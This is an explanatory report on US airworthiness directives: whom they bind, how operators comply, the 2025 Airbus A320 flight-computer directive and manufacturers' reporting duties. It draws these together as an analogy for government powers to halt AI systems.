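# Whom airworthiness directives bind, how operators are made to comply, and what this implies for halting AI systems

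## What is an airworthiness directive, and who is involved in one?

An airworthiness directive (AD) is a rule in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, orders the correction of a dangerous fault in aircraft already in service. It may require an inspection, a repair, a new part, a software change or a limit on how crews fly the aircraft. Regulators in other countries issue equivalents. Anyone who flies an aircraft that doesn't comply with an AD breaks federal regulations, even if the fault lies in another company's design. The manufacturer has separate duties, mainly to report defects and develop the repair. Governments that want the power to halt an AI model must similarly decide whether to give orders to the company that trained the model, the company whose computers run it, or the organisation that uses it.

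The legal basis for ADs is part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition, the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), defines ADs in section 39.3 as "legally enforceable rules" that apply to aircraft, aircraft engines, propellers and appliances (onboard equipment such as instruments and radios). Before issuing an AD, the FAA must find under section 39.5 that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same type design are likely to have it already or develop it later. A crack that the design makes likely in every wing of that type would meet the second requirement, but a crack caused by one careless repair would not.

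ADs apply to whole products, not loose parts. In the preamble to *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), its rewrite of part 39, the FAA explained that an uninstalled part creates no unsafe condition. An AD also continues to apply after an owner modifies the area of the aircraft it covers. One commenter objected that this could ground aircraft whose owners had already made them safe. The FAA replied that it cannot tell whether a modification has removed the danger until the operator demonstrates it.

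### The parties

The design approval holder is the company that holds the FAA's approval of a design. For a complete aircraft, engine or propeller, that approval is the type certificate, and its holder is usually the manufacturer. The responsibilities page of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* lists three tasks for the type certificate holder: to notify the agency of failures, malfunctions and defects, to develop design changes that correct an unsafe condition, and to build the correction into future production.

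The operator is the person or company that uses the aircraft or causes it to be used. The operator need not be the owner, since many airlines fly leased aircraft. The FAA holds owners and operators responsible for complying with every AD that applies to their product.

Mechanics and repair stations do the physical work. The rules on which of them may do it are in the parts of the regulations on mechanics' certificates, airlines and repair stations, not in Part 39.

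An operator that wants to correct the fault in a way other than the one the AD requires usually first contacts its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees it. Part 39 calls such a substitute an alternative method of compliance (AMOC). Anyone may propose an AMOC if it provides an acceptable level of safety. The inspector may comment on the proposal, but only the manager of the office named in the AD can approve it, and the operator may not use the AMOC until then.

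### How a service bulletin becomes mandatory

Manufacturers often publish repair instructions before any regulator acts, usually in a service bulletin, which is generally voluntary for the operator. An FAA legal interpretation gives the general rule that a manufacturer's method is not mandatory unless a regulatory document, such as an AD, specifically mandates it. The FAA (2015) applied this rule to bulletins in a manufacturer's recommended inspection programme and found them optional too, except for inspection requirements already in the programme when the operator adopted it.

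In another interpretation, the FAA explains that if manufacturers' instructions bound operators automatically, manufacturers would in effect be writing federal rules. The FAA has no authority to give them that power, and the public would lose its chance to comment, because public-comment procedures do not apply to private companies.

The FAA therefore makes a manufacturer's bulletin binding by incorporating it into an AD. Under section 39.27, the bulletin then becomes part of the AD. The FAA can change the bulletin's instructions in the AD, and if the two conflict, the operator must follow the AD.

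### From defect report to final rule

An AD begins with data, including the defect reports that manufacturers have to file. The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), an order to the agency's own staff, sets out what happens next. An engineer, or a group of them, first sorts incoming events by type and potential severity. If an event looks potentially unsafe, an engineer estimates the danger to the whole fleet should nobody correct the fault:

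fleet risk = average severity × probability per flight × flights remaining in the fleet's life

In a hypothetical case, if a fault has a one in ten million chance of occurring on any flight, half of such occurrences would end in a fatal accident, and the fleet has 20 million flights left, the expected number of fatal accidents is one. The engineer also works out the risk per flight or flight hour, because a very small fleet can have a low expected total even when each aircraft is dangerous. The engineer then calculates how long it will take for accumulated risk to reach the FAA's guideline, which is how long staff have to find, publish and install a remedy.

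The case then goes to a Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of FAA specialists. The board must review any hazard whose calculated risk exceeds two-thirds of the guideline for mandatory action, and any recommendation for an AD, regardless of the risk. A branch manager and a technical adviser co-chair the board. The engineer who studied the hazard presents the case to at least three other engineers and to staff who know flight testing, maintenance and production. They try to reach consensus, and the responsible manager decides if they cannot. If the risk is above the guideline and the board chooses to do nothing, the branch manager must sign a memo accepting it.

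The design approval holder typically develops the remedy, which the FAA can accept, reject or replace. If the holder is unwilling or unable to develop one, or is no longer in business, the FAA must do so itself. FAA staff compare possible remedies on effectiveness, cost, speed and complexity. The order describes the ideal remedy as cheap, easy, quick, completely effective and free of side effects, but states that no situation meets these ideals.

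For an ordinary AD, the FAA publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* explains that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, applies to ADs because they impose obligations on the public. The act also lets people harmed by an AD challenge it in court.

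When a condition poses an imminent danger, the FAA may skip the proposal and send an emergency AD directly to registered owners and operators. The AD binds them as soon as the agency issues it to them. The FAA then publishes it in the Federal Register as a final rule and asks for comments.

For foreign designs, the regulator in the country responsible for the design normally acts first. The FAA (2022) has a standing order on how its staff turn that regulator's directive into an American one. The FAA can also act on its own, or decide that the risk is too low to need an AD.

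### The A320 flight-computer directive of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched nose-down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to US accident investigators, whose account is reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigation agency, the BEA, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help to control pitch and roll.

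On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. That day it sent operators an urgent service document called an Alert Operators Transmission. Airbus' *ATA 27* (2025), as this document was titled, traced the weakness to one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104. Earlier versions were unaffected, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later confirmed that a software update had introduced the problem.

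EASA regulates the A320's design, so it was the first regulator to act, issuing *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025). The FAA followed on the same day with Emergency AD 2025-24-51. Both acted on a suspected cause. EASA called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the American investigation was still open.

The FAA published its text in the Federal Register on 5 January 2026 as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The clauses show how an AD works.

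The directive's applicability clause lists A319, A320 and A321 models, which the FAA estimated at 2,007 aircraft on the US register. The FAA left out the A320-215, which was on EASA's list, because it had never certificated that model. The directive divides the aircraft into two groups. Group 1, about 550 aircraft by the FAA's estimate, consists of those with an L104 computer in certain configurations. Group 2 is all the rest. Group 2 aircraft needed no work, but their operators could not modify them into Group 1 aircraft.

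Another clause describes the unsafe condition. In the worst case, the elevator (the tail surface that controls pitch) could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

The clause on required action is short because the FAA ordered compliance with EASA's directive, subject to listed exceptions. EASA's directive required operators to replace or modify each affected computer according to Airbus's instructions, so an American airline had to read three documents to learn what to do. The remedy was to go back to an earlier software version, L103+. Where both the computer and the aircraft could accept new software, a mechanic uploaded the old version to one computer, checked its part number, and repeated the job on the other. Otherwise, the mechanic replaced both computers with two that already had the earlier version. Airbus allowed three hours of labour. ch-aviation's *Airlines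 scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), a trade-press report, said that the software change reversed a recent update and that airlines could make it between flights.

The FAA estimated that labour, at $85 an hour, would cost $255 per aircraft and $140,250 for the Group 1 fleet. It had no figure for the cost of parts.

In its document, Airbus marked the timescale and the installation steps "Required for Compliance". The AD made those steps legally binding, and an operator needed an approved AMOC to change any of them. The remaining paragraphs were recommendations.

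Once the compliance deadline passed, an aircraft could not carry passengers until the work was done. EASA required the work before the next flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. The FAA required it "before further flight" once its AD took effect. For operators that received the AD directly, it took effect the day they received it; for everyone else, it took effect on 6 January 2026. On that wording, an American airline that received the AD on 28 November had less time than a European one. If the work could not be done where an aircraft was, the operator could get a special permit to fly it, without passengers and in no more than three flights, to a place where it could be done.

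One of the FAA's exceptions to EASA's text follows from the law on service bulletins. EASA had defined Group 1 by reference to Airbus's transmission in general, but the FAA tied the definition to Revision 01, dated 28 November. Airbus therefore could not enlarge or shrink the American group simply by revising its document.

Under the AMOC paragraph, the manager of the FAA's Continued Operational Safety Branch could approve another method of compliance. Operators were to send requests through their principal inspector or local FAA office, and to notify the inspector before using any approved method.

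Airbus supplied the instructions and referred questions about spares and logistics to Thales, the French electronics company. Operators carried out the installation on each aircraft. Airbus asked them to report back within a week of finishing each one, and had warned them in its transmission that EASA was about to ground any aircraft they had not dealt with. By Airbus's own count (2025), fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still awaited modification by 1 December. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* put the number of potentially affected aircraft in the United States at about 545. American and Delta largely completed the work with little disruption, while JetBlue at first had to ground a significant number of aircraft.

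EASA consulted afterwards, putting a revised directive out for comment in April 2026 and issuing it on 8 July as *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). It replaced the emergency text but kept its requirements, including the ban on putting L104 computers back into modified Group 1 aircraft. Operators could now also comply by following Airbus service bulletins of December 2025 or by fitting other computers that Airbus had since approved. They had seven days from 22 July to amend the flight manuals of Group 1 aircraft.

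## Why does a directive bind the operator and not the manufacturer?

The airlines that had to stop flying their A320s in November 2025 hadn't written the faulty software. Flying an affected aircraft after an AD's deadline without having done what the AD requires violates part 39, but producing a dangerous design does not.

### The legal chain

The FAA's authority comes from Congress. The U.S. Code's *§ 44701. General requirements* directs the FAA Administrator to promote safe flight by prescribing standards and regulations. These cover the design and construction of aircraft, their inspection, servicing and overhaul, and any other practice the Administrator finds necessary for safety. In its own regulations, the FAA chose to give orders only to operators, although nothing in the statute's wording requires that limit.

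Under section 39.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, "[a]nyone who operates" a product that does not meet an applicable AD violates that section. On this wording, an owner who leaves a non-compliant aircraft in its hangar does not violate it. An older version, section 39.3, had much the same effect. When the FAA rewrote part 39 in 2002, it first proposed the heading "Who Must Comply With Airworthiness Directives?" for section 39.7, then withdrew it. The preamble to the 2002 rule explains that the old section had never specified who must comply, only the legal effect of failing to comply. In past enforcement cases, too, the FAA had cited section 39.3, not the AD itself, as the regulation violated.

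Section 39.9 makes each flight of a non-compliant aircraft a separate violation, so an airline that flies one six times a day for ten days commits 60 violations. Violations begin when the compliance time in the AD runs out. An AD may set this deadline in flight hours, landings, engine cycles or calendar dates, or require the work before the next flight. The FAA's 2012 advisory circular on ADs, a guidance document for owners and operators, rejects some owners' belief that they need not comply until the next scheduled inspection.

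The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible" for keeping the aircraft airworthy, expressly including compliance with part 39. Section 39.7 applies to a person who operates the aircraft, but section 91.403 also names the owner, who may never fly it.

Airlines have a matching rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*. Section 121.363 makes each airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness and maintenance of its aircraft. *§ 135.413 Responsibility for airworthiness* does the same for commuter and charter operators.

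### Owners, lessees, pilots and repair stations

The definition of "operate" in the Code of Federal Regulations covers using an aircraft, causing its use and authorising its use, with or without a legal right of control. More than one party can therefore operate the same flight, such as the airline that schedules it and the pilot who flies it. The definition names both owners and lessees, and it seems wide enough to include an owner that authorises a lessee's flights.

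Section 91.403 does not divide the duty between owner and lessee. For a leased airliner in scheduled service, section 121.363 puts primary responsibility on the airline. A lease may require one party to arrange or pay for the work, but that is a private obligation between the two.

Leasing can also delay an urgent warning. According to the FAA's advisory circular, an emergency AD goes by post or fax to registered owners and at first binds only those who have received it. The registered owner of a leased aircraft may be a company that never flies it. The circular warns that the operator may not know about the AD and that safety may suffer. An airline that has not received the AD could keep flying a dangerous aircraft without yet violating it.

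Section 91.7(b), quoted in AMU Magazine's *You’re not the boss of me. . . (I think)*, also makes the pilot in command responsible for determining whether the aircraft is in condition for safe flight, and requires the pilot to discontinue the flight if unairworthy conditions occur. AviationPros' *Airworthiness in Operation* concludes that owners, operators and pilots in command share responsibility for airworthiness. In practice, a pilot is unlikely to spot the wrong software version or a missing clamp behind a panel, and has to rely on the operator's maintenance system.

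An airline may hire a repair station or other company to do maintenance, but under section 121.363 this does not relieve the airline of its responsibility. Under section 121.368, the airline must be "directly in charge" of essential maintenance, scheduled maintenance and required inspections. Its representative need not watch every job but must be available when the contractor needs instructions or a decision. The contractor must follow the airline's maintenance manual and work under the airline's supervision and control. The airline also gives the FAA a list of its contractors, with the addresses where they work and the type of work they do at each, and reports any changes by the end of the month. A 1974 FAA circular already made the owner or operator responsible for ensuring compliance with ADs, even where others had agreed to do the work.

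Mechanics and inspectors can break the rules too. Anyone who carries out a required annual or 100-hour inspection must determine whether the aircraft meets all airworthiness requirements, including ADs. This duty covers only the parts of the aircraft being inspected, but the owner or operator remains responsible for the whole aircraft.

### Which country's directives apply

An aircraft's registration, not its manufacturer's nationality, determines which country's ADs apply to it. ICAO (2011), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, cites the rule in Annex 8 to the international convention on civil aviation that the state of registry determines an aircraft's continuing airworthiness. That term covers issuing ADs. EASA's A320 directive therefore did not by itself bind US airlines, and the FAA had to issue its own for aircraft on the US register.

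*14 C.F.R. § 91.401* also applies the maintenance rules, including section 91.403, to US-registered civil aircraft outside the United States, so an American owner cannot escape an AD by basing the aircraft in another country.

Leasing across borders complicates this, because the country that registered the aircraft may be far from the company flying it. Article 83 *bis* of the convention lets two governments transfer some oversight duties by agreement, and section 44701 authorises the FAA to do so. The FAA can transfer its duties for a US-registered aircraft, including those over certificates of airworthiness, to the country where the foreign operator has its principal place of business. It can also take on duties for a foreign-registered aircraft that an American company operates. It may not transfer duties to a country that it has found is not meeting its international obligations on safety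 oversight.

Since 2018 the statute has also let the FAA accept a foreign AD without writing its own. The AD must come from the country responsible for the design, and that country must have a bilateral safety agreement with the United States. The FAA must have found the foreign certification system as safe as its own, and the foreign authority must use an open process of notice and comment. The FAA cannot accept an AD that goes beyond the safe operation of aircraft. Even when these conditions are met, the FAA may issue its own AD if that is necessary for safety or operational reasons.

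### How far the operator's duty extends

Operators and the FAA disagreed about the new wording in the 2002 plain-language rewrite of part 39. The Airworthiness Directive Implementation Aviation Rulemaking Committee, made up of FAA and industry representatives, took up the dispute, and its *Summary Sheet* (2011) records both sides. The committee's working group asked for a legal opinion rather than a change to the rule. The FAA (2011) published a proposed answer, which drew numerous objections. The FAA's final *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016) answers four questions about how much freedom an operator has once an AD applies, and stresses that the terms of each AD govern what the operator must do.

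The working group disagreed about whether an operator's duty ends once a mechanic has finished the required work. A minority thought it does. Section 39.9 applies where an AD's requirements "have not been met", and the dissenting paper, citing several grammar websites, argued that this tense refers only to operators that never did the work in time. The paper argued that an operator that did the work and later undid it would violate section 43.13(b), a general maintenance standard, and not section 39.7. The majority replied that an aircraft that once complied but no longer does has not met the requirements when it flies.

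The FAA agreed with the majority that operators must keep the modification that an AD mandates. An internal FAA team had made the best argument for this in the committee's record, which was that the minority's reading would let an operator install a required modification, sign the maintenance record and immediately remove the modification without violating section 39.7. The minority could answer that section 43.13(b) would still prohibit the removal, but in the FAA's view, relying on that section would let the operator change the aircraft first and leave the agency to prove that the danger had returned. Under part 39, the operator needs approval before making the change.

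Industry members also worried about ordinary wear. An earlier review team had described a duct clamp that rotated out of its mandated position, apparently through repeated landings, after which someone questioned the operator's compliance. The FAA team doubted that the clamp had moved in service. It found no example of enforcement in such circumstances and wrote that if the operator was not responsible, the FAA would close the case with no action or, at most, administrative action. That may reassure operators about how the FAA uses its discretion, but section 39.7 contains no exception for wear.

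Much of the argument concerned "terminating actions", repairs that end an AD's repeated inspections. Suppose an AD requires an inspection every 1,000 flight hours or the replacement of a part. Operators took "terminating" to mean that the AD would no longer apply, so one that replaced the part might expect to return to its normal inspection every 2,500 hours. The FAA replied that a terminating action ends the repeated inspections but not the duty to keep the new configuration. Operators may do standard maintenance on the modified aircraft without approval, but they need an AMOC to change the required modification. The agency admitted that this could burden operators with AMOC requests for what would otherwise be normal maintenance, and said that it might relax the rule in individual ADs.

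As a result, two physically identical aircraft can come under different rules. If the manufacturer builds a correction into new aircraft before the FAA issues the AD, the AD excludes them, and their operators maintain them under the ordinary rules. An older aircraft with the same correction stays under the AD. The FAA says it issues an AD only when ordinary regulation has failed to prevent an unsafe condition in the affected aircraft. That explains why the older aircraft needed an AD, but it is a less convincing reason for treating the two differently once both have the same design.

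Operators must perform steps that do not themselves remove the danger, such as the manufacturer's instructions for reaching the part, if the AD requires them. Some commenters argued that section 39.11, which describes the contents of ADs, limits the FAA to actions that resolve the unsafe condition. The FAA answered that its authority comes from section 44701 and that it can mandate any action reasonably related to resolving or preventing that condition. Consistent with this, Airbus commented that operators often ask it for complete instructions, including preparation, testing and closing up.

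The industry's practical complaint was stronger than its legal one. Members of the committee's working group described close scrutiny of deviations that did not affect safety, including cases where a service bulletin contained a typographical error or gave wrong instructions for reaching an area. The group also acknowledged that other deviations had left the unsafe condition uncorrected. It wanted bulletins to separate critical steps from steps that operators could do their own way, and it proposed a short form for asking the FAA whether an obvious error required an AMOC. Airbus's 2025 document on the A320 separated steps in a similar way, marking certain ones "Required for Compliance".

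The third question was about the word "applicable" in a 2007 AD on the oxygen generators above passenger seats. The AD required "all the applicable actions" in "the applicable service bulletin". Some operators thought this let them skip steps they judged unnecessary, but the FAA rejected that reading. A bulletin often has different instructions for different groups of aircraft or different findings. For example, a mechanic who finds a small crack may repair it from the standard manual, while a larger crack may need a repair that an FAA office has approved. The applicable instructions are the ones that match the aircraft and its condition, and the operator must follow all of them. ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, objected that this made unnecessary work mandatory. The FAA answered that separating a manufacturer's routine steps from its essential ones in every AD would be impracticable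 or would complicate the repair.

An airworthiness directive still applies when compliance is impossible, for example because the operator has already removed the affected part. Commenters thought it would not, but the FAA replied that under sections 39.15 and 39.17 it does, and that the operator must obtain an alternative method of compliance. The replacement part may have the same weakness, and the FAA had noted in 2011 that a change can even make the danger worse. An operator that cannot show that its change removed the danger should propose specific actions to address it.

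### Alternative methods and repair flights

The AMOC process gives operators some flexibility, but even small departures from an AD can require approval. According to FAA guidance that the committee reproduced, an operator needs an AMOC to use a different fastener from the one an AD specifies, or to follow a later version of a service document than the one the AD names, unless the manufacturer has already obtained approval for that version. In one example, an AD requires a visual check for cracks, but a previous owner has riveted a reinforcing plate over the area. The operator must either find another way to inspect the area or show that the plate carries enough of the load to make inspection unnecessary, and either option needs FAA approval.

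An AMOC can also change the deadline. Commenters in 2002 wanted the FAA to promise approval for any method at least as safe as the AD's own. The agency declined to set a specific standard because unsafe conditions vary so much, and it explained in its preamble that a method can be "acceptable" even if it is not technically equivalent. The FAA can therefore be lenient, but an operator cannot be sure in advance that it will approve a method. Under section 39.21, the office responsible for an AD can provide information about alternatives it has already approved. The FAA does not disclose proprietary details, so another operator may learn that a solution exists without learning how it works.

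A special flight permit, like those available under the A320 directive, gives much narrower relief. It lets the operator fly the aircraft to the place of repair but does not excuse the operator from the repair. Some airlines already have this authority in their operations specifications, the FAA document that sets the terms on which they fly. Others apply to a local FAA office under section 39.23. The FAA may attach conditions, or refuse if it decides the aircraft cannot move safely. It can also rule out such flights in the AD itself when the danger is too serious, in which case mechanics and parts have to come to the aircraft.

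### Reasons for binding the operator

The FAA has given several reasons for binding the operator rather than the manufacturer, mostly while answering narrower questions. One is that an AD is meant to keep products free of identified unsafe conditions whenever anyone operates them. If the only duty were to publish a repair, or even to perform it once, the aircraft could still be unsafe on later flights.

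Directives bind the operator partly because individual aircraft differ. Owners repair and alter their aircraft over decades, and the FAA wrote in 2011 that it lacks the resources to determine the modification status of every product that an AD may cover. This is a good reason to put the duty on a party that can examine the aircraft and its records. But a commenter in 2002 feared that the FAA might write careless ADs if it could leave every unusual configuration to operators and local inspectors, who could not reliably assess the most complex changes. The FAA replied that altered aircraft had always been subject to ADs, but that does not show that operators could handle the burden.

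An internal FAA team, whose views the committee recorded, has since written that operators and field inspectors typically lack the technical details behind an AD. An operator might therefore regard the maintenance practice that caused the danger as a minor deviation. The team cited American Airlines, which had declared its MD-80s compliant although inspectors later found chafed wires. This helps explain why the rules bind the operator, which knows the state of its aircraft, but leave the approval of alternatives to FAA engineers, who know why the remedy has to take the form it does.

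Another stated reason is ease of enforcement. The same team called section 39.7 the FAA's primary means of holding operators accountable, because each flight out of compliance is a separate violation, which can lead to large civil penalties. The team opposed an exception for minor deviations, since inspectors would disagree about what counted as minor. Cases would then depend on whether the operator had honestly and reasonably believed that its deviation was harmless, which is harder to establish than whether the aircraft complied.

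Other reasons are inferences from how the system works. The most important is that an operator can always obey an AD without another company's help, by not flying. In the A320 case, airlines depended on Airbus for instructions, and some needed replacement computers before they could resume flights, but they could all stop flying on their own. An order to the users of any other product would be equally dependable only if those users could also stop using it on their own.

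A related reason is that some faults arise in an airline's workshops, which the manufacturer does not run. An order to the manufacturer alone could not reliably correct them. Until 1965, the FAA could issue an AD only for an unsafe condition related to a design feature. It then extended ADs to unsafe conditions from any cause, including maintenance.

Because an AD binds the operator, it also does not depend on the FAA's power over the manufacturer. The manufacturer may be foreign, as Airbus is, or may no longer exist. Design approvals also pass from one company to another. The sample wording in the FAA's advisory circular includes Learjets whose type certificate Gates Learjet once held and Beechcraft models whose certificate came from Raytheon. This reason is weaker when the manufacturer is a large American company still in business, and the FAA does impose separate duties on manufacturers.

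This shows that an order that left operators out would be unreliable, but not that operators should carry the burden alone. A manufacturer usually knows the design best and is often the only company able to develop a remedy quickly, and in 2005 the FAA adopted a policy describing safety as a shared responsibility.

### Who bears the cost

The main objection to binding operators is that they may have to pay for a design defect they did not cause. They may need to pay for parts and labour, and they lose revenue while an aircraft is out of service. Part 39 contains no rule on who pays and gives the operator no right to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

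Private contracts determine who pays for the work a directive requires. A warranty or purchase agreement may require the manufacturer to supply parts or pay for labour, and a lease may divide the cost between owner and airline. But a warranty may have expired by the time a crack appears in an old aircraft, and someone who bought the aircraft second-hand may have no contract with the manufacturer.

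A contract can shift the cost but not the duty to comply. Section 39.7 has no exception for an operator that is waiting for a manufacturer to honour a warranty. If the promised part arrives late, the operator may have a claim for its losses, but it cannot fly the aircraft in the meantime without an alternative method of compliance or a special flight permit. The directive still applies if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, even though the warranty may then be worthless.

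## What must the manufacturer do?

The manufacturer's duties come mostly from part 21, which requires it to tell the FAA about dangerous defects, to design a correction if the FAA asks for one after issuing an AD, and to make the technical data available to operators. Part 39 doesn't order it to repair aircraft that other companies fly. Without the manufacturer's help, the FAA would struggle to write many ADs, and operators could often comply only by grounding their aircraft.

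### Which defects the manufacturer must report

Section 21.3 applies to holders of type certificates and their licensees. It also applies to holders of supplemental type certificates (which approve modifications to an existing design), parts manufacturer approvals (for replacement or modification parts) and technical standard order authorisations (for items such as seats and radios that meet an FAA minimum standard). Each company reports only on what it manufactured.

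Under paragraph (a), the company must report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has resulted in one of 13 listed occurrences. Under paragraph (b), it must report a defect that it determines could result in one, if the product has left its quality system. For example, if a brake part breaks on landing because of a flaw in the metal, and the brakes fail, the company must report this under paragraph (a). If it then finds the same flaw in unbroken parts that it has already shipped, it must report those under paragraph (b). It does not have to report flawed parts that it catches in its own factory. The FAA's advisory circular *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010) therefore urges manufacturers to define clearly where their quality systems end.

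The 13 occurrences include engine failures, fires that start in faulty equipment, toxic gas in the cabin, and leaks of flammable fluid where there is normally an ignition source. They also include the loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic power system on the same flight, the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, and flight-control malfunctions that interfere with normal control of the aircraft.

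A manufacturer need not report an event under paragraph (a) if it determines that improper maintenance or use caused the failure, that someone else has already reported it to the FAA, or that someone has reported it under the separate rules on accidents. According to the circular, the manufacturer need not report a part that wears out because a mechanic neglected it, but should report a nut that cracks because of a hidden defect while a mechanic is tightening it as instructed. The manufacturer itself decides whether maintenance caused the failure, although it has an obvious interest in blaming the mechanic.

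As the section is worded, these exemptions apply only to paragraph (a). An engine manufacturer that knows an airline has reported a failure does not have to report that failure too. But if the manufacturer determines that a defect in other engines already in service could cause more failures, it must still report that defect.

Foreign manufacturers are largely exempt from the duty to report failures to the FAA under section 21.3. A JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command in October 2025, which seems to fit the section's entry on flight-control malfunctions, but the section exempts products that foreign companies build under US type certificates for imports. The FAA relies on foreign regulators to report hazards under their agreements with the United States.

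### When the 24 hours begin

A company must report within 24 hours after it "has determined" that a reportable failure, malfunction or defect has occurred. A report due on a weekend can wait until Monday. The report must identify the product and system involved and describe the problem, as far as the company has that information, but it need not fully explain the cause.

The regulation doesn't limit how long a company may take to reach its determination. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, a web page for manufacturers, lists investigating an event and deciding whether it is reportable as steps that come before the report. Read literally, the rule allows a company to investigate for six months and report the next morning, and it requires no report if the company never reaches a conclusion. A prompt investigation can bring an AD and angry customers sooner, so a manufacturer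 has some reason to go slowly. To prove a violation, the FAA would have to show what the company had concluded and when.

There is a reasonable case for letting the company investigate first. Smoke in a cabin may come from a design defect, a mechanic's mistake or a passenger's battery, and the FAA would learn little from many unexamined reports. In the circular, the FAA also mentions cases where a manufacturer has reported only preliminary information, and asks manufacturers to keep it informed of progress. A company can therefore report before finishing its analysis, but section 21.3 doesn't require it to.

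Other sections of part 21 leave less to the company's judgement. Section 21.9, on replacement parts, applies to anyone who "knows, or should know" that a part is likely to end up on a certificated aircraft. A similar test in section 21.3 would let the FAA act against a company that had ignored clear evidence. Section 21.4 covers extended operations, in which aircraft fly routes far from a diversion airport. For twin-engine aircraft approved for these operations, the holders of the aircraft and engine type certificates must report every month on how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet, whatever the cause. If the aircraft may fly up to three hours from an airport, the manufacturers must issue service information to keep the rate at or below one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. A company can't put off a monthly report by prolonging an investigation. Rates suit events that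 are easy to count but would be less useful for a new kind of software fault. Anyone drafting a law on AI incident reports must also choose whether the duty to report depends on the company's judgement, on what it should know, or on a regular count of events.

### Reports from operators

Airlines, charter operators and repair stations also have to report failures to the FAA under their own parts of the regulations, mostly in service difficulty reports. For example, an operator must report an in-flight engine shutdown that damages the engine or the aircraft's structure. The manufacturer may then omit its own report, but according to the circular only if it knows that the other report exists.

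The manufacturer can compare events across many airlines and trace them to the design. But operators see the symptoms of a fault on their own aircraft, often before the manufacturer hears of them. Their reports therefore limit how long a manufacturer can keep a visible problem to itself. These reports are little help with a fault that produces no symptoms until something else goes wrong.

Under section 21.3(f), if an accident investigation or a service difficulty report shows that a product is unsafe because of a defect in its manufacture or design data, the FAA can ask the production approval holder for the results of its own investigation and for any corrective action it has taken or proposed. The production approval holder is the company with FAA permission to build the product, and it usually holds the design approval too. If existing products need correction, it must send the FAA the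 data needed to issue an appropriate AD, so the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence for a rule that will bind its customers.

### Designing the correction and sharing it

If the FAA has issued an AD and finds that the design must change to correct the unsafe condition, section 21.99 requires the type certificate holder to submit suitable changes for approval when the FAA asks (current text in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*). Once the changes are approved, the holder must make the descriptive data available to all operators of products already certificated under that type certificate.

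In practice, manufacturers often start work much earlier, as Airbus did when it issued instructions on the same day as the A320 directives. If there is no unsafe condition, the holder may propose a safety improvement but doesn't have to. If the FAA approves it, the manufacturer must make information about it available to operators.

Section 21.99 sets no deadline, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to produce enough parts, install them or pay for the work. Design approval holders may charge for the data they must make available, as the FAA (2005) confirmed in a policy statement on the duties of manufacturers and operators.

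Under section 21.50, design approval holders must also make available the maintenance instructions that operators need in ordinary service, formally called Instructions for Continued Airworthiness. Section 91.403(c) makes one part of these instructions, the airworthiness limitations section, binding on operators. The FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2005), the agency's reply to industry comments on the new policy, acknowledges that many older aircraft came with maintenance manuals that contained much of the same information but no airworthiness limitations section.

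### Why the FAA began setting deadlines for manufacturers

The FAA issues a general rule instead of an AD when it wants to raise the safety standard across many types of aircraft at once. Until the early 2000s, it usually addressed such rules to operators and relied on manufacturers to supply the necessary designs and instructions voluntarily. In its 2005 policy statement, the FAA judged that this had generally worked but described cases in which operators received help too late.

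One was the programme to reinforce flight-deck doors. The FAA had expected airlines to have about a year to modify their fleets. According to the Air Transport Association (ATA), the US airlines' trade body, more than half of the installation period had passed before the FAA approved the first of the 22 designs that ATA members needed. The FAA attributed the delay to developing and certifying the doors. It does the certifying itself, so manufacturers were not solely to blame.

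A programme to convert class D cargo compartments to class C, which have fire detection and suppression, went badly for a different mix of reasons. One type certificate holder did not develop the modifications in time for operators to comply. Some operators that had bought conversions from holders of supplemental type certificates reported frequent part failures, part shortages and a lack of technical support.

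Some delays were much longer. Manufacturers took ten years to develop some of the service information that operators needed for ADs on thrust reversers, which help to slow an aircraft after landing. In 2005, operators were still waiting for one manufacturer to finish assessing the repairs in certain structural manuals, which it had promised to do by 1993.

ATA argued that airlines had carried all the risk of delay because a single deadline covered designing, certifying, producing and installing the product. Airlines could start installing it only after other parties had finished the rest. ATA wanted the operators' compliance period to cover only the work that operators do themselves.

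The FAA responded by setting separate deadlines. Where a general rule could fully achieve its aim only with timely information from design approval holders, the FAA would propose requiring them to provide it by a certain date. It would consider how complex the data was, whether many types needed similar improvements, and whether the improvement had to last for the aircraft's whole life. A manufacturer could hire another company to do the work but would remain fully responsible for it. It would not have to provide data on modifications that other companies had designed, though it might have to explain how to assess the effects of those modifications on its own design.

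The policy left the AD process unchanged, which is a weakness because some of the worst delays involved ADs. The thrust-reverser work involved ADs, and so did ATA's examples of the 737's rudder controls and the floors of converted 727 freighters. For an AD, the manufacturer still has no fixed deadline for submitting design changes. FAA staff can allow for this when they set an AD's compliance time, but if they allow too little time, the operator bears the consequences.

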